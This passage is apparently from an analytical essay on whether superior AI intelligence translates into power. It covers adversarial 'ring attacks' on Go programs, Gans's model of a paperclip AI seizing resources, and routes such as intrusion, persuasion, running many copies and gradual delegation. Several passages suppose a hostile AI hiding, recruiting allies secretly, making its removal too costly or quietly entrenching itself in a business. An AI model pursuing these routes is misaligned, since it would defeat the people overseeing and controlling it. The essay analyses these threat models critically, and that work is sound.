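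- Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which a defender and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other. The final defender usually beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computation, beat it in 81 percent of games at a moderate search setting.
- They also built a Go program on a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. Ring attacks beat it too.

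The defenses helped somewhat. Attackers generally won less often when the defended programs searched more, and the best attack on KataGo's strongest network of May 2024 won 56 percent of games at a high search setting, compared with 97 percent for the original attack on the undefended program. But the programs seem to have to learn each variation of the attack separately, while people find the variations about equally easy to deal with.

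A defender using this method against a dangerous AI would need a copy that could be attacked thousands of times without learning from the attacks. Developers do have copies of their own models. KataGo also can't change its play between games, whereas a person who lost twice to the same trick would start to watch for it, and a more general AI might too. An AI could also use the method against people, who surely have blind spots of their own. Leela's training against imitations of human players is already a mild version of this.

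### How small edges add up

A small advantage in each game can become a near certainty over many. *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares Carlsen's highest rating, 2882, with the 3358 of Komodo, probably the top chess program in 2016. The difference is 476 points, so Komodo's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) ≈ 0.94

If Komodo won each game with a probability of 0.94, its chance of winning at least three games out of five would be

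0.94⁵ + 5 × 0.94⁴ × 0.06 + 10 × 0.94³ × 0.06² ≈ 0.998

Carlsen's chances would fall from about 1 in 17 in a single game to about 1 in 500 in the match.

Branwen's calculation treats the expected score as a probability of winning, but an expected score also counts draws. A score of 0.94 could mean 88 wins, 12 draws and no losses in every 100 games. Komodo would then fail to win the match only if all five games were draws, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches. The conclusion still holds, but the exact figure of 99.8 percent is correct only if there are no draws.

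Much smaller advantages also add up over enough games. A player who wins 55 percent of the time, with no draws, wins a best-of-five match only 59 percent of the time. Over 101 games, that player comes out ahead 84 percent of the time, and over 1,001 games about 99.9 percent.

All of this assumes that the stronger side can keep playing after a loss. If people would shut it down after its first failure, it has to win every time, and its chances shrink with each contest, as they do with each step of a long plan. With a 94 percent chance of winning each contest, it would win fifty in a row less than 5 percent of the time. An AI that trades shares could lose often and keep going, but one that was secretly breaking into well-guarded computers might be stopped after a single failure.

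### What games leave out

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that games give misleading intuitions about superintelligence. They accept that machines are far better than people at chess, and that a person working with a chess program can hardly improve on its advice. But they attribute this to speed, and think that few important tasks need very fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. When a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and stay in charge of the rest. They therefore expect AI to outperform people by as much as it does in chess on few real-world tasks.

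The odds matches partly support them, since Leela's advantage shrank so much when people had time to think. But speed of calculation can't be the whole explanation. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players when it doesn't look ahead and just picks the move its network prefers. Through an enormous number of practice games, it has acquired better judgment than nearly everyone.

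The better reason to distrust games as evidence may be that they allow so much practice. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out elsewhere in the essay that self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar cycle of experience and retraining, because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. An agent also can't practice by fighting wars or running for office thousands of times.

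Odds matches also forbid the humans to use computers. An amateur with an extra knight and a copy of Stockfish would easily beat Leela. Narayanan and Kapoor say the proper comparison is between an AI and people who have AI to help them, and on that comparison most of the machine's advantage in the table disappears. In a real conflict, how much AI help reduced the machine's advantage would depend on whether people had AI systems about as capable as the hostile one and could trust them.

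Chess and Go also have fixed rules that both players know, and both can see the entire position. The players take turns, so a machine that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for its opponent. Outside games, a faster agent could sometimes act many times before anyone responded, though not if each action had to wait for a delivery or a person's signature.

The real world offers far more possible moves than any board game. Several commenters on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* think this favors the more intelligent side. Extra intelligence helps far more in chess than in tic-tac-toe, and they expect it to help even more outside games. One compares people acting in the real world to a four-year-old who is playing their third game of chess and keeps forgetting half the rules. Hoel expects the opposite, because complexity makes the results of a clever move harder to predict.

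A beginner's experience, described in the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, fits the commenters' view. This player had lost several times to Leela when it started without its queen, but won on about the ninth attempt when it started without its bishops and knights. With so few pieces left, Leela had only a handful of possible moves late in the game, and the beginner could check each one for danger. Two bishops and two knights are together worth more than a queen, so the larger handicap could also explain the win. But the account is consistent with Leela's habit of keeping pieces on the board.

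More possible moves can help the weaker side too. The Go program KataGo still had a blind spot because Go has far too many positions for any program to practice them all, and an attacker that could barely play found it. People defending themselves would also have moves that no chess player has, such as cutting off the electricity or changing the rules.

The same freedom makes Hoel's image of a single drone facing a map full of enemies less convincing. In that image, the machine begins an open war alone against a united humanity. One commenter on the chess experiment replies that a smarter side with fewer resources would try to avoid that fight by hiding, making alliances and building up its strength in secret. Unlike chess pieces, people can be persuaded to change sides, and they do so quite often.

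## From a good plan to control over resources and people

Carrying out a plan can take money, equipment or permission that the planner doesn't have. An AI starts with whatever computers, accounts and instructions its developers and users have given it. A plan that needs more than that has to include a way to get the rest.

### Authority and trust

Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together, and much less from clever scheming. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, and that government gives its president a lot of authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading about this because their designers meant them to reward strategic reasoning.

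If the president orders an aircraft carrier to move, it moves. A cleverer person who phoned in the same order would be ignored unless they could pass for the president. The forum post *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* calls the president's kind of power "keyholder" power. A billionaire has it too, because banks act on the right signature and passwords. Intelligence can be a way to gain such power without being given it, which the post likens to privilege escalation, the computer security term for gaining more access to a system than its owner allowed.

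The post's author thinks that power grows roughly in proportion to the power one already has. Suppose one investor has $1 million and earns 5 percent a year, while a far better investor has $1,000 and earns 50 percent. In the first year, the first gains $50,000 and the second gains $500. The better investor would take about 19 years to overtake the other, if such returns remained available. Intelligence raises the rate of growth, but someone who starts with little can still have less power for a long time.

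The author still suspects that a sufficiently intelligent machine could make a sudden jump in power, for example by inventing tiny self-copying machines. But they doubt that any individual has made such a drastic jump since people invented property and rank. They also see a weakness in the comparison with chimpanzees. When humans rose to power, no other species protected its resources with bank accounts or passwords, but an AI would face a world full of them.

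Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent capability from leading to power, and many of their tools come from ordinary computer security. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access that its task requires. Developers can also add monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and make the system's actions reversible.

For example, a company could let an AI pay invoices of up to $1,000 to a fixed list of suppliers. However intelligent the AI was, it could not wire itself a million dollars unless it found a flaw in the payment software or got help from someone with more authority. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about such limits partly because they don't expect AI to become meaningfully more capable than people using AI. They say control will be easier still if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded.

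### An AI that has to pay for its own rise

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) modeled an AI that starts without power and has to use resources to gain it. The model draws on Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which takes over all the world's resources to make more of them.

Gans starts from an existing model of a "jungle" economy, in which the strong take from the weak. Each person has a level of power between 0 and 1, and can seize everything that belongs to anyone with less. The AI begins at 0 and owns nothing. It can raise its power to a level y by spending c(y), perhaps on better ways to bargain or to use force. What it has left for paperclips is

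F(y) − c(y)

where F(y) is everything owned by people with less power than y. The AI chooses the y that leaves it with the most. As an illustration, suppose that 100 units of resources are spread evenly over the scale, so that F(y) = 100y.

| Cost of reaching power y | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 50y² | It takes all 100 units, having spent 50, and keeps 50 |
| 100y² | It stops at y = 0.5, where it has taken 50 units, spent 25 and kept 25 |
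| 1 + 50y² | It can't start, although taking everything would leave it with 49 units |

In the second case, going further would use up more resources than it gained. In the third, the AI has no way to supply the first unit. Gans argues that the AI must draw the resources for each increase in power from what it has already seized, so a takeover can begin only if the first step requires no resources. He says philosophers usually assume the AI will get its start through persuasion or trade. A small gift can therefore make a large difference. In the third case, a loan of slightly more than one unit would let the AI seize everything instead of nothing.

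The model doesn't allow coalitions, so it leaves out the source of power that Patel considers most important. The AI has to become stronger than the strongest single person, but it never has to face everyone at once, and it can't recruit allies. It can also use its power without giving anything up, which is rarely possible with armies or police forces.

Gans then argues that even an AI that could take over might choose not to, because it would have the same problem controlling its creations that people have controlling it. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in power. Such a specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI and take its resources, leaving it with no paperclips. The paperclip AI would foresee this and leave the specialist switched off. It would still switch on specialists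 in research, which couldn't take anything from it.

One reply is that the paperclip AI could design the specialist to hand over what it seized. Gans doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be certain it had enough power and would keep gathering more. His argument is much weaker for an AI that can increase its own power while keeping its original goal. Such an AI needs no separate specialist, so takeover becomes possible again. Gans says his paper can't determine which kind of AI is more realistic.

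The assumption of separate specialists looks doubtful. A person who learns to negotiate doesn't become someone else with different aims, and an AI might not either. Gans's result also covers only AIs built for purposes other than gaining power, so a government or a criminal group could still build one for that purpose.

### Discoveries that have to wait for experiments

An AI with few resources might try to gain power by inventing something that others need or can't defend against. Inventions usually depend on facts that nobody has recorded yet, and someone has to do experiments to find them.

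Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, considers how fast this could go. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic and wrote the essay in 2024 to describe what might go right with AI. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He rejects the idea that it would transform the world in days, and also the idea that it would add very little. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds to output, and Amodei thinks people should ask the same about extra intelligence. An air force with no spare planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that could hold intelligence back:

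- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow and animals age no faster for a clever experimenter, and many experiments have to follow one another because each depends on the last.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict much better than people do now.
- People impose constraints, including laws, rules for clinical trials and their own reluctance to change habits.
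- Physical laws set limits, for example on how densely a chip can pack its transistors.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time as more intelligent systems find ways around them. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or build a bigger particle accelerator sooner. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks the rate of these discoveries could be ten times higher with many more talented researchers.

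His best evidence is that some discoveries came much later than they could have. Biologists have known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. This suggests that they lacked insight more than equipment. But we know only in hindsight that CRISPR was worth pursuing. Biologists in the 1980s also had many promising ideas that failed, and even a much more intelligent researcher might have needed experiments to tell which ones would work.

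A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone can be confident that an AI couldn't speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. Nobody can be, but finding a way around a bottleneck may itself take experiments and equipment. The human constraints would also affect a hostile AI differently. Amodei notes that an AI with good aims wouldn't break laws or harm people to go faster. A hostile AI could ignore the rules for clinical trials, but it might then have to hide its laboratory and purchases, which would also slow it down.

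Scientists who use AI already report such bottlenecks. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 44 percent said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years toward later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Forty-one percent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The scientists came from online panels, which may have included too many frequent users of AI (Hall, 2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

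Checking takes time too. Among scientists who saved time with AI, 89 percent spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but someone has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system to confirm what it does. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

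A simple formula shows how much slow steps matter. If AI makes a share p of a project's work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster.

| Share of the project's time that AI speeds up | Whole project if that part is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.05 times faster | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
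| 90 percent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

The first row matches an example in Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses take up 5 percent of a project, doing them a hundred times faster saves less than 5 percent of the total time.

The share varies widely between fields. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzed 207,000 research sessions and used an economic model to explore how far AI might speed up research. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with AI's present abilities, and would grow as much as 15- or 16-fold if AI did every step that isn't physical. These are scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts. In the simple formula above, a sixteenfold speedup is possible only if the remaining steps originally took about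 6 percent of the time. In biology and chemistry, laboratory work limits the gains, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

People can also speed up the physical steps, but this usually takes money. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Drug design is only one of the six parts of its system, which also include rapid chemical synthesis, quality control, and tests on cells and mice. An AI with the same idea for a drug but no such laboratory would have to build one, rent one, or persuade a laboratory's owner to help.

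Laboratories and staff let a company turn an AI's ideas into results much sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports doubts about presenting an AI system as the discoverer, because new knowledge normally comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools. Whoever deserves the credit, an AI that depends on other people's tools can discover a great deal and still be unable to use its discoveries for its own purposes.

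### Breaking into computers

An AI may be able to gain access to computers through software flaws, without needing a laboratory. These flaws let an intruder use other people's accounts, data and machines, and an AI can search for these flaws as fast as it can compute.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on November 24, 2026, that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). According to the agency, compared with people working without AI, AI agents search faster and more thoroughly, learn at once from their failures, and cost little to run in large numbers. They can take minutes to find a forgotten password or key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly every attack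 the agency had seen. The agents were also easy to detect, although future ones may be better at hiding.

A preventable attack still succeeds against an organization that hasn't taken precautions. Suppose one organization in a thousand has left a key where an intruder can find it. A person who can examine ten organizations will probably find nothing, while an AI that can examine 100,000 will find about a hundred keys. Searching widely is much more useful to an attacker that will accept any victim, such as a thief, than to one that needs access to a particular, well-guarded system.

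These findings describe the tools ordinary criminals were using that fall, which relied on cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The most capable models can do more. A week later, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI changes the risk for every organization. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, although nobody had planted a flaw in it. The November finding is therefore good evidence about common attacks, but it doesn't show how well the same precautions would work against the best models.

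Intrusion is the clearest case in which intelligence can replace permission. Gans's first free step might be a stolen account. But an intruder can easily lose the power it gains this way. The owner can change the password, a bank can freeze a transfer, and a company can disconnect its machines and rebuild them. To keep what it has taken, an intruder must stay hidden or make its removal too difficult or damaging. Stolen access also doesn't make anyone trust the thief. Someone who takes over a general's email account can send orders only until another officer calls the general to check.

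### Persuasion

An AI could get people's help by talking to them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. As with forecasting, they think people are already close to the limit of what is possible.

Self-interest is essential to the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize tests in which people lose little or nothing by being persuaded. In one set of tests, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, which is very different from handing over the keys to a server room. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any AI.

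*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of recent years, which measured the effect of 19 language models on the opinions of 76,977 people in Britain across 707 political issues. People talked with a model that argued for one side, then rated their agreement from 0 to 100. On average, the conversations moved opinions by about 9 points compared with a control group, and the most persuasive combination of methods moved them by about 16. In follow-ups a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

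More capable models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, doubling an effect of 9 points would take roughly 400,000 times as much computation. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51 percent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims and also made more false ones.

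An earlier experiment found a similar pattern for written messages. In *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of the difference came from basic competence, such as staying on topic, which the best models had already mastered.

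Firmly held views are harder to change, though how far models shift them varies between countries. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had models argue for candidates in real elections. Among 2,306 Americans, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and a model supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. The larger shift was about four times the effect of typical video advertisements in earlier presidential elections. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by around 10 points.

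Studies of opinions about policies and attitudes toward candidates do not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because the participants gave up nothing by changing their minds, and many presumably thought they had learned something. A quiz experiment with 1,242 people comes closer. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), some participants took a quiz with bonuses for correct answers while either a person or an AI model tried to steer them toward particular answers. The human persuaders could earn bonuses too. People followed the model's advice 68 percent of the time and the human's 60 percent. When the aim was to mislead, the model lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the human persuaders by about 8.

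People in that experiment did lose money because of an AI, which misled them more effectively than the human persuaders did. But the stakes were small, and the quiz takers believed they were choosing the right answer. The human persuaders had a reason to try hard but weren't trained professionals. So the prediction remains untested for large sacrifices and for skilled human persuaders. The explanation behind the prediction looks weaker than the prediction, because special training raised a model's persuasive effect by half, which shouldn't have been possible if persuasion were already close to its limit.

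The experiments provide little evidence that an AI could talk anyone into anything. They measured average effects over large groups, and an average shift of 9 points is possible even if most people hardly change their minds. Such an effect may be enough for an AI that needs only a few helpers out of millions, and the AI doesn't have to predict how any one person will behave. But it does need people to listen. The researchers paid their participants to take part, while an AI outside a laboratory has to compete for attention. Trust also takes longer to win than agreement in one conversation, and an AI that people caught lying would lose much of it.

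### Thousands of copies

A commenter on Patel's post argues against picturing the AI as a single agent, as the discussion has so far, because software can run as thousands of nearly identical copies that pursue the same goals. Human groups have to combine people with different abilities and aims, so power goes to whoever can direct them. Copies of one AI could have both a physicist's understanding and a politician's social skills, and might not need anyone to keep them working together.

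Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million copies at ten times human speed could do as much thinking in a day as ten million people. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if recent trends in hardware, investment and software lasted another decade, companies could then run about ten billion times as many copies as they can now. Even if investment stopped growing, the cost of a fixed AI task might fall to a quarter of its level each year, so a task that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They add that more advanced models may need far more computation, which would reduce these gains.

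Copies would solve part of the problem that Patel describes. A large organization spends much of its effort on contracts, supervision and office politics, because its members want different things. An AI whose copies shared a goal would have an enormous workforce it could rely on. But copies may not share a goal. Companies usually give them separate tasks for separate customers, and one copy may be checking another's work. Identical copies would also share any blind spots, like those found in the Go program KataGo, so a trick that defeated one might defeat them all.

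Having more copies doesn't give an AI authority over anyone else. A million copies have no more right than one to sign a contract or command a soldier. More copies make every route to power faster, but they need computers that somebody owns and supplies with electricity, and an AI that can't pay for this still depends on the people who do.

### Firms that compete in ordinary ways

Patel expects AI to gain influence through business, as automated firms outcompete the rest. No AI has to deceive or outwit anybody for this to happen. Customers buy from an automated firm because its product is cheaper or better, suppliers sell to it because it pays on time, and investors fund it because it makes a profit. The firm acquires money, equipment and trust the way successful firms always have.

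A modest advantage can become a large one if it lasts. If automated firms started with 1 percent of an economy and grew by 20 percent a year while all other firms grew by 3 percent, they would make up half of the economy after about 30 years. If they grew by 50 percent a year, it would take about 12 years. Their growth would probably slow as they ran out of customers to win from other firms, but the example shows that control of most resources can change hands without a dramatic contest.

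Competition also gives other firms a reason to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that most of the benefit of automation disappears if a person has to approve every decision an AI makes. In their view, either that person usually ends up approving decisions without really checking them, or the firm loses to a competitor with fewer safeguards. If an AI makes 5,000 decisions a day, a manager who spends 30 seconds on each needs nearly 42 hours to check them all.

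Narayanan and Kapoor propose checking systems in other ways, through audits, monitoring and limits on what an AI can do. They expect the market to favor this, since badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using. Their main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo has a reputation for caution and the best safety record among the companies they compare. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and was due to shut down in 2025, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety helped cause these results, although four companies are a small sample.

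This is good evidence that customers and regulators can punish failures they can see. A crash is easy to notice, but owners would find it much harder to notice a system gradually arranging the business so that nobody can replace it, while making excellent decisions by every measure they check. The market rewards reliable performance, and an AI could perform reliably for years whatever its aims.

At first, the power would belong to the firms' owners. An AI that only carries out their wishes has a lot of influence over events but little power of its own, because the owners can change its instructions. It gains power to the extent that they stop understanding its decisions or would lose too much by overruling them.

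### Power that people hand over

People outside business may give AI authority for similar reasons. A minister might first ask an AI to summarize reports, then to recommend a policy, and later to carry out any policy below a certain cost. Each step saves time, and by the last one the AI decides how the government spends some of its money. It gains this authority without defeating the minister or persuading anyone to act against their interests as they see them.

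This route avoids most of the obstacles that a lone, hostile AI would face, because people supply the passwords, the budget and the legal authority themselves. It may be enough for the AI to be cheaper than the best human expert and available at any hour. It doesn't have to be more intelligent than that expert, let alone everyone else combined. Some human leaders have also gained power by being useful to people who already had it.

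AI could therefore be dangerous without a single intelligence outwitting the whole world. The fourth step of the five-step argument is that others cannot match or block the agent. When AI gains authority through markets and delegation, others could block it but don't want to. Greater intelligence is then less decisive than the strong claim implies, because the outcome depends on what people choose to allow. Evidence against superhuman persuasion or long-range planning is also less reassuring than it seems.

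Narayanan and Kapoor expect a constant temptation to let AI handle whole tasks from beginning to end, but say that losing oversight is risky, which will discourage people from giving up too much control. They also expect AI adoption to take decades. Electric generators were common for nearly 40 years before they did much for productivity, because factories first had to change their layout and the way people worked. In dangerous fields the delay may be longer, since regulators demand evidence before they allow a new system.

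A slow handover gives people time to notice mistakes, but they can take authority back only if they have kept the skills needed to replace the AI. A government that uses AI to plan its electricity supply can switch to another system as long as it has engineers who understand the network. If it stopped training them twenty years earlier, ministers may still have the legal right to dismiss the AI but no safe way to run the network without it.

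## Whether intelligence can keep increasing itself

An AI with enough computers could design a better AI, and its successor could do the same. I. J. Good expected this process to become an "intelligence explosion", and the last of the five steps from intelligence to power depends on it. Few people now deny that AI can help improve AI, but people disagree about whether each gain makes the next one come sooner and how far the process can go.

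### A model of runaway growth

Let I stand for an AI system's capability. If the system works on its own improvement, its growth might follow

dI/dt = cI^k

The left side is the speed at which capability grows. The constant c sets the overall pace, and k sets how much a more capable system speeds up further growth. Under this equation, each doubling of capability takes 2^(1−k) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling always takes one year.

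| k | Second doubling | Ten doublings (1,024-fold growth) | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 1,023 years | The same amount of growth every year |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 75 years | Growth slows relative to size |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 0.7 years | 3.3 years | Infinite after 3.4 years |
| 2 | 0.5 years | Just under 2 years | Infinite after 2 years |

When k is above 1, doubling times shorten so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a few years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth and credit Ray Solomonoff with first discussing it for self-improving AI in 1985.

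No real system can follow the last two rows for long. With k at 2, the fortieth doubling would take less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and nobody could train or test a new AI in that time. Chips, electricity or experiments would start to limit growth much earlier, and the curve would bend into an S. Genewein and colleagues say it is unknown when such limits will begin to matter for AI research.

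A limit is also hard to detect from far below. Suppose we multiply the right side of the equation by (1 − I/L), where L is the highest capability possible. When I is 1 percent of L, the limit slows growth by only 1 percent. We can therefore learn very little from early acceleration about whether the limit is a hundred or a million times the present level.

The value of k depends on the scale too. Suppose a test score rises by one point each time engineers use ten times as much computation, and computation grows tenfold a year. The same progress then looks exponential when measured in computation and linear when measured in points. An argument about k therefore means little without a stated measure of I.

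### Naam's shrinking successors

Ramez Naam argued that hard problems would hold AI back, and *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a calculation he used to illustrate this. Suppose that designing a system of intelligence N takes N² units of work, and that a team with intelligence 1 does one unit in the time available. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team does two units, so it can design a system of level √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70 percent of its own level. If we continue the calculation, that system can design one of level 1.19, the next reaches 1.09, and the levels keep falling toward 1.

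The example gives the AI less time than it gave the people. By the example's own rule, a level 1 team needed four units of work to design a level 2 system, so it must have taken four times as long. In the same time, the AI does eight units of work and can design a system of level √8, or about 2.83, which is better than itself. To reach level 4 it needs 16 units, which takes twice as long as the team took to reach level 2. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last, as in the first row of the table. So if difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, growth is slow, but there is no decline.

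Gwern Branwen's simpler objection is that the AI could copy itself. The copy would be as intelligent as the original, so no successor has to be worse. Copies could also share the work. If it divided perfectly, eight copies of the level-2 AI could design the level-4 system in the time the team needed for a single unit.

Work rarely divides that well among people. Yudkowsky recalls a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated online under the guidance of four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributes the result to how slowly people communicate. Copies of an AI could exchange information much faster, but eight copies might still do less than eight times the work of one.

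Branwen's second reply is again that an AI could acquire more hardware. Its intelligence could then keep growing even if each doubling took more computation than the last, as long as somebody built and powered the extra machines.

The third reply matters most for the question of power. A process that levels off far above human ability would still be important, and neither Good nor Vinge required it to go on forever. Branwen compares it to a runaway train, which doesn't have to reach the speed of light to escape its operators. Human brains have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. Each extra neuron probably added less ability than the one before, yet humans control what happens to cats. Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with a huge difference in power. But the comparison with cats can't show where improvements in AI would level off, and accumulated knowledge explains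 part of the human advantage.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that people who expect an intelligence explosion rely on implausible assumptions about growth. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A process can go no faster than its slowest essential part allows. Energy and materials are finite. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only roughly linear gains in what computers could do. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad when they call sustained hyperbolic growth "a strong assumption".

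Computer chips are the standard example of the first point. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that a doubling in 2014 took about 18 times as many researchers as one in the early 1970s. Over some 21 doublings, that is an average increase of about 15 percent per doubling.

Whether such an increase prevents a runaway depends on who does the research. If AI does all of it and each doubling of capability also doubles its research speed, the next doubling needs 15 percent more work but takes only 57 percent as long. Growth then accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. But if a doubling of capability raises research speed by only 10 percent, each doubling takes about 5 percent longer than the last.

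Thorstad's observation about computing power makes the slower case more plausible, because a large increase in resources may produce only a small improvement in useful ability. He generalizes from several technologies, none of which carried out the research that improved it. His argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts runaway growth in intelligence, but it doesn't rule out such growth.

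### Whether an AI can improve without new data

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) examines Bostrom's version of the growth model, in which intelligence grows at a speed equal to "optimization power" (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how strongly the system resists improvement). If the AI's own effort rises in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out and intelligence grows at a constant speed.

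To find out which is more likely, Benthall looks at prediction, since an AI that can't improve its predictions can hardly become more intelligent. He lists four ways to predict better:

- **Accuracy:** The AI can calculate more exactly what its evidence implies, but nobody can do better than an exact calculation.
- **Speed:** It can find faster methods until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
- **Starting assumptions:** Better ones would help, but the AI has no way to choose them intelligently before it has seen any data.
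- **Data:** It can learn from more informative observations, but it has to get them from the outside world.

Benthall concludes that an AI would not get very far by rewriting its own software. It would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and both might become harder to get as it improved. He recommends that people worried about AI pay more attention to policy on data access and storage.

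The limits on accuracy and speed are real, but Benthall doesn't estimate how far today's systems are from them. An AI could make its software a million times more efficient before the difficulty of improving it further became "infinite". His point about data is stronger because it applies from the beginning. The need for data also limits progress in some subjects far more than in others. For example, a program can generate its own practice games in Go, but somebody has to test a new drug.

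AI research is somewhere in between. Researchers find out whether a training method works by training a model with it, which takes computers and time but no animals or patients. AI companies already have the computers, so the data for improving AI may be much easier to get than the data for using it in medicine or politics.

### Brains, civilization and bottlenecks

François Chollet, whose essay also used the no-free-lunch theorem, places the limit on intelligence outside the brain. He argues that tuning an agent's brain can't make it arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt can't arbitrarily increase a factory's output. Human brains, he writes, "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Billions of people built up the necessary knowledge over thousands of years, with the help of books, computers and the internet. So he doesn't expect a superhuman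 AI to be able to build something greater than itself, any more than a single person can.

Chollet thinks civilization has been improving itself all along, and that its progress has been steady rather than explosive. Whenever one part of a system gets better, another part becomes the bottleneck. Even within a single brain, smarter parts would be harder to coordinate.

Yudkowsky answers by imagining AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster inside a simulation, where they can use computers but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. He accepts that waiting for computers would hold them back, and guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50 instead of 1,000. Even that would be an enormous change, which is hard to explain if brains were never a bottleneck. As for coordination, he argues that the evolution of larger human brains points to increasing returns to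 brain size over the last few million years.

He also points out that people work around bottlenecks. The world economy did not run out of wheat in the year 1200 and stop growing, and it has grown exponentially since. This is a good answer to the claim that self-improving systems show only linear or S-shaped progress. But evidence of exponential growth is not evidence of an intelligence explosion, because exponential growth can be slow. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double.

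Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear. He attributes this to human bureaucracies and doesn't expect it of a single AI, but he offers no evidence for that in his reply. Boaz Barak, who agrees with some of Chollet's essay, thinks that science has been accelerating because its results help scientists do more science. Computer simulations help physicists, for example, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers.

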